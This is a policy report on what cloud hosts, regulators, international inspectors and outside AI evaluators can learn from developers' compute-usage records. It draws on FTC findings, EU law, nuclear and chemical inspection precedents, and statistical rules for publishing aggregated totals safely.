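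Employees carried some of the knowledge between companies. At least one partnership let the companies place employees in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. One host described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive.

Most of this information reached the hosts through contracts, meetings and shared staff. A host that receives a partner's model specifications doesn't have to estimate the number of layers from network traffic. Metadata is therefore likely to matter more to a host like SpaceX, whose disclosed agreements with Anthropic cover computing capacity but not access to Anthropic's technology. The FTC staff mention information, such as usage figures, that hosts may gain by monitoring their customers, but they don't measure how much it adds.

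The public version of the study also hides which company wrote most of the documents, so readers can't tell whether a given finding concerns Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The companies supplied information only up to September 2024, and OpenAI has since signed agreements with other hosts. The report doesn't assess whether anyone broke the law, and it presents the views of FTC staff, not of the commissioners. However, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said it showed how such partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition".

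### How much more a host knows than an outsider

Training compute is a useful test of the host's advantage because outsiders work hard to estimate it. OpenAI had not published the training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that specialises in such estimates, could say only that GPT-5 "likely" used less.

A company that had hosted both training runs could compare their chip-hours directly. If each run's average utilisation was between 30% and 40%, the comparison would be off by a third at most, so the host could rank the runs correctly unless they were fairly close in size. Chip types, number formats and reinforcement learning would still complicate the comparison, but the host would start from measured chip-hours, whereas an outsider has to infer a figure from prices, speeds, staff remarks and press reports.

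Analysts, including those at Epoch AI, use satellite images to estimate a data center's power capacity from its visible cooling and electrical equipment. That capacity can be a good guide to how many chips the site could hold, but the images don't show who uses the chips or whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

Colossus 1 was part of SpaceX's own AI operation before May 2026, and Anthropic used all of it afterwards. The buildings and cooling equipment would have looked much the same from above in both periods. An outsider who treated its 220,000 chips as H100s running at 40% utilisation would calculate that they could perform about 7×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, around 18 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But if Anthropic used the site only to serve Claude, none of that compute would have gone to training.

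Outsiders sometimes learn more from documents and leaks than from images. The number of chips Anthropic rents comes from SpaceX's filing. Axios also cites a report by The Information that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though it was unclear whether the cause was weak demand or inefficient use. A host with hourly chip readings could tell which, because idle chips and badly used ones produce different records.

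The host's lead is therefore largest for facts that change from week to week, such as the split between training and serving, and smaller for the size of a site or contract, which often becomes public.

### Setting prices and allocating chips

A host could use records of a customer's demand in negotiations. If the customer's chips were almost fully used every afternoon, the host would know that the customer could not easily give them up. The useful records are chip activity at peak hours and the gap between the chips a customer reserves and those it uses. A host can collect both without network logs.

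The sums are large enough to make this attractive. A 5% increase in Anthropic's monthly fee would bring SpaceX an extra $750 million a year. The contract fixes the price until 2029, but after the first three months either party can seek to renegotiate it by threatening to give notice. SpaceX would know how heavily Anthropic used the site, but not what other hosts had offered.

Public prices leave a lot of room for bargaining. Anthropic pays about $5.30 per GPU-hour, and Google will pay about $11.50, assuming both use all their chips all month. Newer chips may account for much of the difference, and the contracts may include different amounts of other equipment. The gap shows that chip counts alone are a poor guide to price, but not that either customer got a bad deal.

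Control over the chips could be more valuable than a higher fee. SpaceX tells investors that the agreements let it reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needs to. Musk wrote that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". SpaceX would be able to see from usage records when withdrawing the chips would hurt a rival most.

The FTC staff raise the possibility that a host could limit other developers' access to chips to favour its partner. They quote an internal document in which one host complained that a few large customers used a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs and that steep discounts encouraged hoarding. This shows that the host examined GPU use by customer to manage its capacity, as hosts ordinarily do. The staff don't report any case of a host using such records to disadvantage a competitor.

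### Timing a launch

To launch just before a customer, a host would need to know the customer's release date at least a few weeks ahead. Bookings of serving capacity would predict that date better than the end of pretraining would. The installation of a new model on thousands of serving chips would predict it better still, but the host might then have little time left.

Some hosts learn a model's launch date more directly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other developers' models through their cloud platforms. In at least one of the partnerships the FTC staff examined, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud. The partner had to prepare for the launch, so it must have known the launch was coming. At least one partnership also gave the host advance notice of some important decisions.

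The staff don't document a host that changed its own launch date because of what it learned this way. Such a case would be hard to prove, since developers also follow one another's public hints and test versions, and two launches in the same week could easily be a coincidence. To show misuse, an investigator would need internal messages linking the new date to the customer's records.

### Copying design choices

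A host needs the most detailed records, namely network flows or communication logs from a training run, to infer design. LLMPrism shows that a host can work out the parallelism layout from network flows, but SpaceX could learn much less from Anthropic's serving traffic.

A host could also copy only a limited amount from these records. Knowing a rival's parameter count or ratio of experts might save the host some expensive experiments, but it would still lack the training data and the methods used to process it. The host might gain more from learning how much the rival had decided to spend on a run, because this suggests that the rival's own tests justified the expense.

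The documents collected by the FTC come closest to evidence of copying, but they concern richer information than metadata. One internal document described a risk of hosts "cloning" their partners' research. At least one host had access to the text its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on it. The FTC's staff don't say that this plan broke a contract.

### Deciding what to build and whom to back

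The FTC study offers much stronger evidence that hosts use customer information to make investment decisions. A host has to choose a data center's location and design years before it opens. The host can choose better if it knows how fast a large customer's chip-hours are growing, how the customer uses memory and networks, and what the customer expects to order.

One host said internally that its partnership provided a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It expected the partnership to improve its chips, networks, software and data centers, and to help it compete against other clouds. At least one host compared the use of its own models with the use of other companies' models on its platform, and based business decisions on the results.

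The report documents these uses but doesn't establish that they are misuses. Developers often want a host to anticipate their needs, because they benefit from chips and networks that suit their models. The objection is stronger when the host uses a customer's growth to decide which competing product to build. The FTC staff leave open how far hosts shift their own model strategy towards the types of model they see becoming popular.

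A host could also use the same records to guide an investment in the customer, since it would see a jump in usage before outside investors saw it in revenue figures. SpaceX expects to sign more leases, and could use the records to decide how much capacity to build. A year of records from Anthropic and Google would be a good guide to how long such leases last and how quickly customers outgrow them.

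### Contracts, internal barriers and reputation

A contract can forbid most of these uses. To cover metadata clearly, it would have to name telemetry and network records, limit their use to purposes such as billing, maintenance and security, and keep them from the host's own model developers. These terms would be hard to enforce, because if an employee looks at a dashboard before a pricing meeting, the price will show little sign of it. Access logs would help, but the host keeps those too, so the customer would need a right to audit them.

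Internal barriers between the cloud business and the model team could reduce the temptation, but they are harder to maintain near the top of a company, where executives divide scarce chips between customers and the company's own projects. SpaceX promotes its flexibility to divide chips this way when it pitches to investors, and someone there has to compare Anthropic's needs with Grok's.

The FTC study gives a reason to be cautious when hosts claim to keep parts of their business separate. At least one host had said publicly that different teams handled its investment in a developer and the developer's commitment to buy cloud services, and that the two were separate. Internal documents suggested that multiple companies viewed them as linked. This evidence concerns deal-making, not access to telemetry, but it suggests that separate teams can still work toward the same strategy.

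Money and reputation may deter SpaceX from spying on customers more than any rule does. In 2025, its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year would be nearly five times that revenue. A customer that suspected spying could leave, and other developers would hesitate to sign. Musk compared the arrangement to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites on "fair terms and pricing", a business that also depends on rivals' trust.

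The strength of a threat to leave depends on the customer's alternatives. The FTC staff note that OpenAI still seemed to be moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after it announced the switch in 2019. A model served on NVIDIA chips should be easier to move, but finding hundreds of thousands of available chips in 90 days would be difficult. Anthropic is adding other sources of computing capacity. According to capefearadvisors, it has agreed to use up to two gigawatts of AMD chips, the first half of them in early 2027, and to lease about 401 megawatts from the data-center company TeraWulf from late 2027.

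A developer could also limit what each host can infer by dividing its work among several. It could train on its own chips or with a host that has no rival model, and use a competitor only to serve its models. A host's concern for its reputation protects customers least when misuse is hard to detect. For example, Anthropic would notice immediately if SpaceX took back its chips, but it might never learn that someone had studied its daily load.

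### The Digital Markets Act

Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper, a large platform that the European Commission has designated under the Act, from using business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. The rule covers data that customers generate by using the service, expressly including aggregated data and data that the gatekeeper can infer from customers' commercial activities. A gatekeeper therefore could not avoid the rule just by aggregating the records.

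The Act lists cloud computing as a covered service, but the ban applies to a company's service only after the Commission designates it. No cloud service had been designated when the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in November 2025. It aimed to finish them in about 12 months. A company has six months to comply after designation, so if the Commission designated either service in November 2026, the ban would take effect for that service around May 2027.

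Designation would still leave gaps. The Act's usual thresholds include 10,000 business users in the EU each year, which a general cloud service is much more likely to reach than a data center with one or two enormous tenants. The Commission can designate a company that misses the thresholds, and its two cloud investigations use this power, but neither concerns SpaceX. The Act applies only to services for business users established in the EU or for end users there, so a lease between two American companies for chips in Tennessee might fall outside it.

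The United States has no equivalent rule for cloud hosts. General competition law could apply, but a case would require evidence of harm to competition, and the FTC staff did not try to establish such harm. The law firm Troutman (2025) considers the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation appears to be changing the FTC's priorities.

### The Amazon marketplace case

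The nearest precedent comes from online shopping, where Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own products there. The European Commission began investigating Amazon's use of sellers' data in July 2019 and set out its preliminary findings in November 2020. Amazon's retail business could see non-public figures on sellers' orders, shipments, revenue and visitors. The Commission preliminarily concluded that Amazon fed these figures into automated systems that helped it set its own offers and make business decisions.

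Amazon disagreed but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022. For five years, neither Amazon's employees nor its automated tools may use non-public seller data in its competing retail business, and an independent trustee monitors compliance. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission never formally found that Amazon had broken the law, and it imposed no fine.

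This case closely resembles cloud hosting in several ways. Amazon obtained the records by running a service that its competitors needed. Much of the data was quantities and dates, not secret designs, and the systems combined figures from many sellers. The case also shows that a company's own policy may not be enough. Amazon had a rule against using individual sellers' data to develop its own products, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that employees had done so.

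However, sales data is much easier to act on than cloud metadata. A retailer that sees a lamp selling well can stock a similar one. A host that sees a customer use 10 million GPU-hours still has to infer what the customer is making and whether it is any good. Model marketplaces, where a host can see which rival models its customers choose, resemble retail more closely than the lease of a building full of chips does.

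The legal position also differs. The Commission's case depended on its preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany. SpaceX is a new supplier of cloud capacity and would be hard to describe as dominant. Most marketplace sellers also had to accept Amazon's standard terms, whereas Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and can negotiate its own. It could ask for the protections that Amazon's sellers obtained only after a three-year investigation, including an independent monitor with access to the host's internal records.

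## Evidence from inspection regimes and reporting laws

Governments could obtain the records that hosts hold by requiring developers to report them or by sending inspectors. Few governments sell AI models, so they have less reason than a host like SpaceX to study a developer's demand or prices. They may still have strategic reasons to study the records, and the danger depends on who receives them.

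### What each recipient could gain

A domestic regulator could learn each developer's timetable and training spending from chip-hours and run dates. Holding these facts about several competitors would make it an attractive target for hackers and foreign spies. Its staff could also carry this knowledge to a competitor without taking any documents, because the size and start date of a rival's next training run are easy to remember.

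An international inspectorate that checks whether many countries are keeping to a treaty would hold comparable records from all of them. Governments nominate or lend some of the staff at such bodies, and a few inspectors may still feel loyal to the government that sent them.

Inspectors from a rival state could do the most damage. Suppose two states each double the compute of their largest training run every six months. If inspectors calculate that the other side's run is four times as large as their own side's, they can estimate that it is a year ahead. An error of 16%, as in the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, would change that estimate by less than six weeks. However, a lead in compute isn't always a lead in capability. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek reported better results on many tests.

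The records could also help a rival state choose targets. Site power readings suggest which data center is running the largest job, and network-flow records may show which storage machines receive its checkpoints, which would tell a spy where to look for the weights. A state that had sabotaged a rival's chips could check the restart records to see if the sabotage had worked. The state could be sure only if the sabotage caused a lot of damage, since even Meta's healthy Llama run stopped several times a day.

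### What AI verification proposals protect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Two rely on devices outside the chips. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure quantities such as power. In the sensor method, a trusted group of computers would repeat parts of a declared training run to check the declaration. Inspectors would then compare the compute used by all declared work with the total estimated from the sensor readings, and a large gap would suggest hidden training.

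Baker and colleagues want all of this to be confidential, meaning that it protects sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". In a footnote, they say that narrow access doesn't count as a leak if it serves only to verify the agreed rules. An inspector could therefore learn a rival's total compute this way without breaching confidentiality, even though that figure is enough to estimate the rival's lead.

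The scheme would probably make such estimates more accurate over time. One open research problem on their list is predicting the best utilisation a given workload could achieve on a given cluster, and the power it would draw. A solution would make hidden training easier to catch and reduce the error from guessing utilisation.

Inspectors would also need to know where the data centers are, since a state could otherwise train models at a secret site. Baker and colleagues note that these locations could inform enforcement. The same locations could equally inform an attack. Baker and colleagues do warn, though, that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They recommend covering only large-scale computing, vetting the taps and sensors thoroughly, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

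A data center that both sides have checked and trust might protect usage records as well. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose one in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The data center could run privacy-preserving computations, which produce an answer without revealing the inputs. If the inputs included chip-hours and power readings, inspectors could learn that no training run had exceeded a limit without learning the size of any run.

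The scheme would still reveal some information. It also needs special-purpose hardware inside each state's data centers, and whoever installed or checked that hardware would learn where the sites were and roughly how many chips they held. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will find ways to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious work.

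They also say that states lack reliable, detailed knowledge of one another's computing, because satellite images and intelligence operations show only its general outline. They use this to argue for cooperative inspections, but it also means that raw usage records would be valuable new intelligence for a rival.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart in June 2025, argues that states need not wait for this technology because greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for it. This would allow an agreement to start sooner, but human inspectors would see far more than a yes-or-no answer, including at least the chips, the cooling equipment and the layout of the site.

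### Reporting duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to report before release. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or after learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

For Llama 3.1 405B, such a notice would have been due before pretraining was half finished. At 41% utilisation, Meta's 16,384 chips would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 days and finished the run's computation in about 66. The deadline would have fallen on day 31 at the latest. With 100,000 H100s, a developer would pass the threshold in three days. The duty to notify can also begin before training does, because a developer that has set aside the chips for a run usually knows how much compute the run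 will use.

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that they planned within the next six months. Companies would also have reported plans for any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 101,000 H100s at their BF16 peak or half as many at their FP8 peak. The bureau could then have asked about security, ownership of the weights and the results of safety tests.

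If a run began six months after the report, took two months and led to a release one month later, the government would have known about the run nine months before the public could use the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent the bureau suggestions on testing and security in October 2024. The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, on 20 January 2025.

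California has since introduced a narrower duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

| Duty | When the government receives the information | What it could disclose before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification, Article 52 | Within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that the model will meet it | That a large run is planned or under way, and its approximate compute |
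| EU technical documentation, Article 53 | When the Commission's AI Office asks for it | Architecture, parameter count, training time, compute and release date |
| US proposal of 2024, never in force | Every quarter, up to six months before a run | Planned runs and very large clusters |
| California's 2025 law | Normally every three months | Risks from internal use, but no training schedule |

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Such information could include chip-hours and run dates, so the Act protects usage records more explicitly than Baker and colleagues' definition does. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it.

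Article 78 limits what officials may do with the information, but they still know it. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Separate rules for EU staff ban officials from disclosing secrets after they leave and require them to declare new jobs for two years. It would still be hard to prove that a former official had used a remembered compute figure to advise a competitor.

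The US proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes it a crime to disclose information that a company has asked the government to keep confidential. However, the president can allow disclosure by determining that secrecy is against the interest of national defense. A developer would therefore have had to trust both the bureau's staff and future presidents to keep its information confidential.

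### Commercial secrets in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to protect industrial secrets for decades. Its inspectors visit civil nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The agency's 1972 model agreement limits it to requiring the minimum information it needs. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can keep the documents on its own premises and let inspectors examine them there.

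A state can also ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors then measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves the area without studying the step itself. The AI equivalent would be to meter a cluster's total compute without recording the traffic between its chips. This would hide the architecture, but a rival would still learn the total compute.

The agreement bars the IAEA from passing a state's information to other states, except that it may give its Board of Governors what the board needs to know. The board's members are states, and one of them could be a rival of that state.

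Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium for reactor fuel but can also enrich it for bombs, needed further protection. Between 1980 and 1983, six countries worked out a compromise with the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, between 4 and 12 a year at plants below a certain capacity. The operator had to let them in within two hours, which was enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to hide the production of weapons-grade uranium.

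The countries had good reason to be careful. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the centrifuge company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them to help build its nuclear weapons programme. His case shows how much information one person can take to another country, but it is little evidence of how often inspectors leak, because Khan was not an inspector.

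### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed confidentiality rules of the older treaties, because its inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies. Its Confidentiality Annex requires the inspectorate to collect as little information as possible, share it only with staff who need it, and store it where practical in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

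The inspectorate's director-general must investigate suspected breaches and can punish staff. The annex also sets up a commission to settle disputes. But the annex exempts the organisation from liability if its staff break confidentiality, so a company whose secret was leaked might have no one to claim damages from except the person responsible.

The annex protects declarations less than the IAEA's model agreement does. It entitles member states to receive one another's initial and annual declarations so that they can judge compliance for themselves. If an AI treaty copied this rule and its declarations listed training runs, every member would be entitled to see its rivals' training timetables.

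If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request an inspection at short notice. The inspected state can then use what the treaty calls managed access, which includes removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and switching off devices that display data. It can also limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of banned chemicals and their breakdown products, which keeps the rest of a product's recipe secret.

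### The US objection to biological inspections

These protections didn't persuade the United States to accept a similar system for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and countries spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add one. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. He argued that it would endanger national security and confidential business information while doing little to reveal whether a country was cheating.

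Supporters of the protocol replied that the draft had confidentiality rules and gave the host country a lot of control over what visitors saw. Their reply weakens the claim that companies would have lost many secrets, but it doesn't address Mahley's other complaint. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, so a visitor who sees less of a plant may learn less about whether it is legal.

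For AI, the trade-off depends on the rule. If the rule limits compute, inspectors could use usage records to check compliance, a real benefit to weigh against the risk of a leak. A rule about training data would be closer to the biological case, because the same records would reveal the developer's timetable without showing whether it had complied.

### Iraq as a test of abuse

The best-documented abuse of an inspection regime took place in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM depended on member states for staff, equipment and intelligence.

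In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq. Some of the eavesdropping had begun as part of the inspections, because UNSCOM believed Iraqi security services were hiding weapons. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who knew how they communicated and moved could use this to find either the weapons or him. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country.

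In a further report that March, the Washington Post cited US government employees and documents as saying that American intelligence had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications. The military analyst William Arkin argued that the targets of American and British air strikes in December 1998 reflected what inspectors had learned about the Iraqi leadership's security.

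Iraq is an extreme case because it had lost a war, was concealing information from inspectors and had little power to choose the terms. Two countries negotiating an AI treaty as equals could both examine the monitoring equipment before installing it, as Baker and colleagues propose. But the Iraqi case shows that monitoring equipment can be more dangerous than the readings it is supposed to collect. A network tap on a training cluster would be even more sensitive than a camera relay, because the model's data would pass through it.

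The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but get none in return. These changes addressed the problem of divided loyalties, which a confidentiality clause alone could not have done. They came too late to repair trust quickly, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

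### From short visits to continuous records

Many of the older protections work because inspectors are only there for a short time. A plant operator can cover a machine for an afternoon, but there is no similar way to hide activity from a power meter that takes a reading every second. The table applies the older protections to continuous digital records.

| Protection | Where it comes from | Would it work for continuous records? |
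|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents stay on the state's premises | IAEA model agreement | Yes, if inspectors can confirm that the records are complete and unaltered |
| Inspectors measure only what enters and leaves a sensitive step | IAEA model agreement | Partly; it hides architecture but reveals scale and dates |
| Analysis reports only whether something banned is present | Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, for rules with a clear limit |
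| Storage without the name of the site | Chemical Weapons Convention | Weakly; only a few sites can hold the largest runs |
| Secrecy agreements for former staff | Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, but breaches are hard to detect |
| Time to cover equipment or log off computers | Centrifuge plants; Chemical Weapons Convention | No; the meter keeps recording |
| A limited number of visits | Centrifuge plants | Only if inspectors open a sample of the records |

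In the 1990s, nuclear inspectors continuously monitored the pipes at Capenhurst, a British centrifuge plant, with an instrument designed to show whether the uranium gas was low-enriched but not its exact enrichment. A compute meter could similarly report only whether a site had passed a limit. Both sides would still have to trust that the meter did nothing else, a condition that UNSCOM's relays failed to meet.

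A sealed log could have the same effect as a limit on the number of inspection visits. The state would record usage continuously on its own premises, and inspectors would later read only a few days chosen at random. With 4 days a year, they would have a 51% chance of picking at least one day from a 60-day training run. With 12 days, the chance would be 88%. If they picked such a day, they would learn that a large run was under way then, but not exactly when it began or ended. The state couldn't pause the run for the inspection, because it wouldn't know in advance which days inspectors would choose.

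The log would have to be tamper-proof. The same method would be much less effective at enforcing a limit on total compute. Inspectors could estimate the total from a sample of days, but the estimate would be rough with only 4 or 12 days.

### Terms for outside evaluators

AI companies began to admit a different kind of inspector in 2026. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some confidentiality terms of their own.

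Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

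Compute use and training schedules aren't among the three exclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts the company can't share publicly. METR's staff may therefore see usage records that Anthropic would not want them to publish. If those records include network traffic or communication logs, staff could infer parts of the model's architecture from them, which would make the exclusion of architecture details difficult to maintain.

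On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. This access reveals much more than metadata, since a checkpoint gives the parameter count directly.

OpenAI restricts what the assessors can see and publish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons including security and intellectual property protection. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms, which allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish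 what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The companies' earlier contracts gave evaluators less freedom. Excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define confidential information as any knowledge of OpenAI's business, products, suppliers or technology that an evaluator gains through its work, which is broad enough to include chip-hours and run dates. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret.

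Both companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported in October that they were discussing whether employees should watch evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone from working inside more than one company at a time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods. But METR works with both companies, so a ban on individuals would not by itself stop information from moving between two METR teams.

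METR relies on internal rules to prevent this. METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, ranging from public information to closed projects. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model's abilities, its developer or the dates of its evaluation, and they refer to the model by an animal codename.

Staff also get warnings about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a screen outside a room or a bet on a public prediction market, either of which can reveal a project. Even denying that METR has access to a model can reveal information by elimination. Knowing that an evaluation is booked can help someone predict a release, since companies often commission outside tests shortly before launch.

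Outsiders can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

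## Statistical tests of aggregation when there are few firms

Secrecy agreements work only if the people who have seen a record keep quiet about it, whereas aggregation removes detail before the record reaches them. National statistical offices have long collected figures such as turnover from companies in confidence and published the totals. Their tests for whether a total is safe to publish also work for chip-hours, but totals are harder to make safe when only a few firms contribute.

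### When a total exposes a contributor

If only two firms contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. For example, if SpaceX had published only the combined total of roughly 435,000 GPUs that it agreed to lease to Anthropic and Google, Google could have subtracted its own 110,000 to get Anthropic's 325,000. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting published totals, therefore gives three contributors as the usual minimum. The US Census of Agriculture also withholds totals that cover fewer than three farms.

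Three contributors may still be too few if one of them is much larger than the rest. For this problem the guide recommends the p% rule, under which a total is unsafe if:

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% of the largest contribution

The rule focuses on the second-largest contributor because that firm can estimate another firm's figure most closely. When it subtracts its own contribution from the total, it gets the largest firm's figure plus those of the smaller firms. If the smaller firms add little, the result is close to the largest firm's figure.

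Suppose p is 10 and firms A, B, C and D use 50, 30, 15 and 5 million chip-hours in a month. The total is 100 million, and removing A and B leaves 20 million. This is more than 5 million, which is 10% of A's figure, so the total passes. B can subtract its own use from the total, but this shows only that the other three firms used 70 million, which is 40% more than A used.

Now suppose three firms, A, B and C, use 50, 45 and 2. The total is 97, and removing the two largest leaves 2, so the total fails the test. B can subtract its own 45 and learn that A and C used 52 together. A therefore used at most 52, which is 4% above the true figure. If B also knows that C could not have used more than 2, it can place A between 50 and 52.

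A rule that limited only the largest firm's share would miss this. In the second case, A accounts for 52% of the total, far below a limit of, say, 90%. sdcTools calls such a rule inadequate because it ignores what the second-largest firm knows.

### What rivals and hosts already know

The p% rule assumes that B has only a very rough idea of what the smaller firms use. A stricter version, the (p,q) rule, assumes that B can already estimate their combined use to within q%. A total is then unsafe if the smaller firms' combined use is below p ÷ q times the largest firm's use.

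With p at 10 and q at 20, the smaller firms would need to use at least half as much as A. In the four-firm case they use 20 and would need 25, so a total that passed the p% rule now fails. B would estimate the smaller firms' use at between 16 and 24, subtract this from 70, and place A between 46 and 54. B could plausibly make an estimate this good from leases and securities filings, at least for firms that rent most of their chips.

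A host may know several contributions exactly. sdcTools describes a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies behind a total and can therefore calculate the fourth company's figure. A host that served B, C and D could calculate A's figure the same way. Even a host that served only B and C could subtract their combined 45 from the total of 100 and get 55, which is 10% above A's true figure.

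Companies under common ownership also have to count as one contributor. A total for SpaceX, Cursor and Anthropic has two contributors, because SpaceX owns Cursor.

sdcTools considers it essential for an office to keep the value of p secret. If B knew that the four-firm total had passed at p = 10, it would know that C and D together used at least a tenth as much as A. This would reduce its upper limit for A from 70 to about 64. Secrecy would be difficult under an AI treaty, because the parties would probably negotiate the value of p themselves.

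### The former US antitrust test

Competition authorities have faced a related problem, because companies that exchange figures can use them to coordinate prices or wages. In policy statements issued in 1993 and revised in 1996, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and pay in health care. They would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

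- a third party ran it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic;
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, on a weighted basis;
- recipients could not identify any provider's prices or pay from the results.

The limits on number and share are much stricter than the p% rule at p = 10. If no firm exceeds 25%, the two largest make up at most half the total, so the remainder is at least twice the largest contribution. The second-largest firm's upper estimate of the largest contribution is then at least three times the true value.

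Few totals for frontier AI would probably pass. Five of the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 develop leading models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. A total for these five would just meet the minimum number of firms, but their average share would be 20%, so a firm only a little larger than average would break the 25% limit. The total would also fail if any two of them merged.

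The agencies no longer endorse the test. In her speech *Remarks at GCR Live* (2023), Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that an exchange with five contributors can still cause harm, especially if together they hold a large share of the market. She also argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable, and that an intermediary can make an exchange more harmful. As an example of weak aggregation, she cited *Todd v. Exxon*, in which 14 oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged pay data and the court concluded that they could effectively break the combined figures down again.

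The Justice Department withdrew the policy on 3 February 2023, the day after her speech. In its announcement, *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements*, the department called the policy "overly permissive" on information sharing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on 14 July, according to National Law Review's *FTC Joins DOJ In Withdrawing from Long-Standing Health Care Antitrust Policy Statements* (2023). In its notice, the FTC objected that companies had relied on the safety zone in industries it was never meant for.

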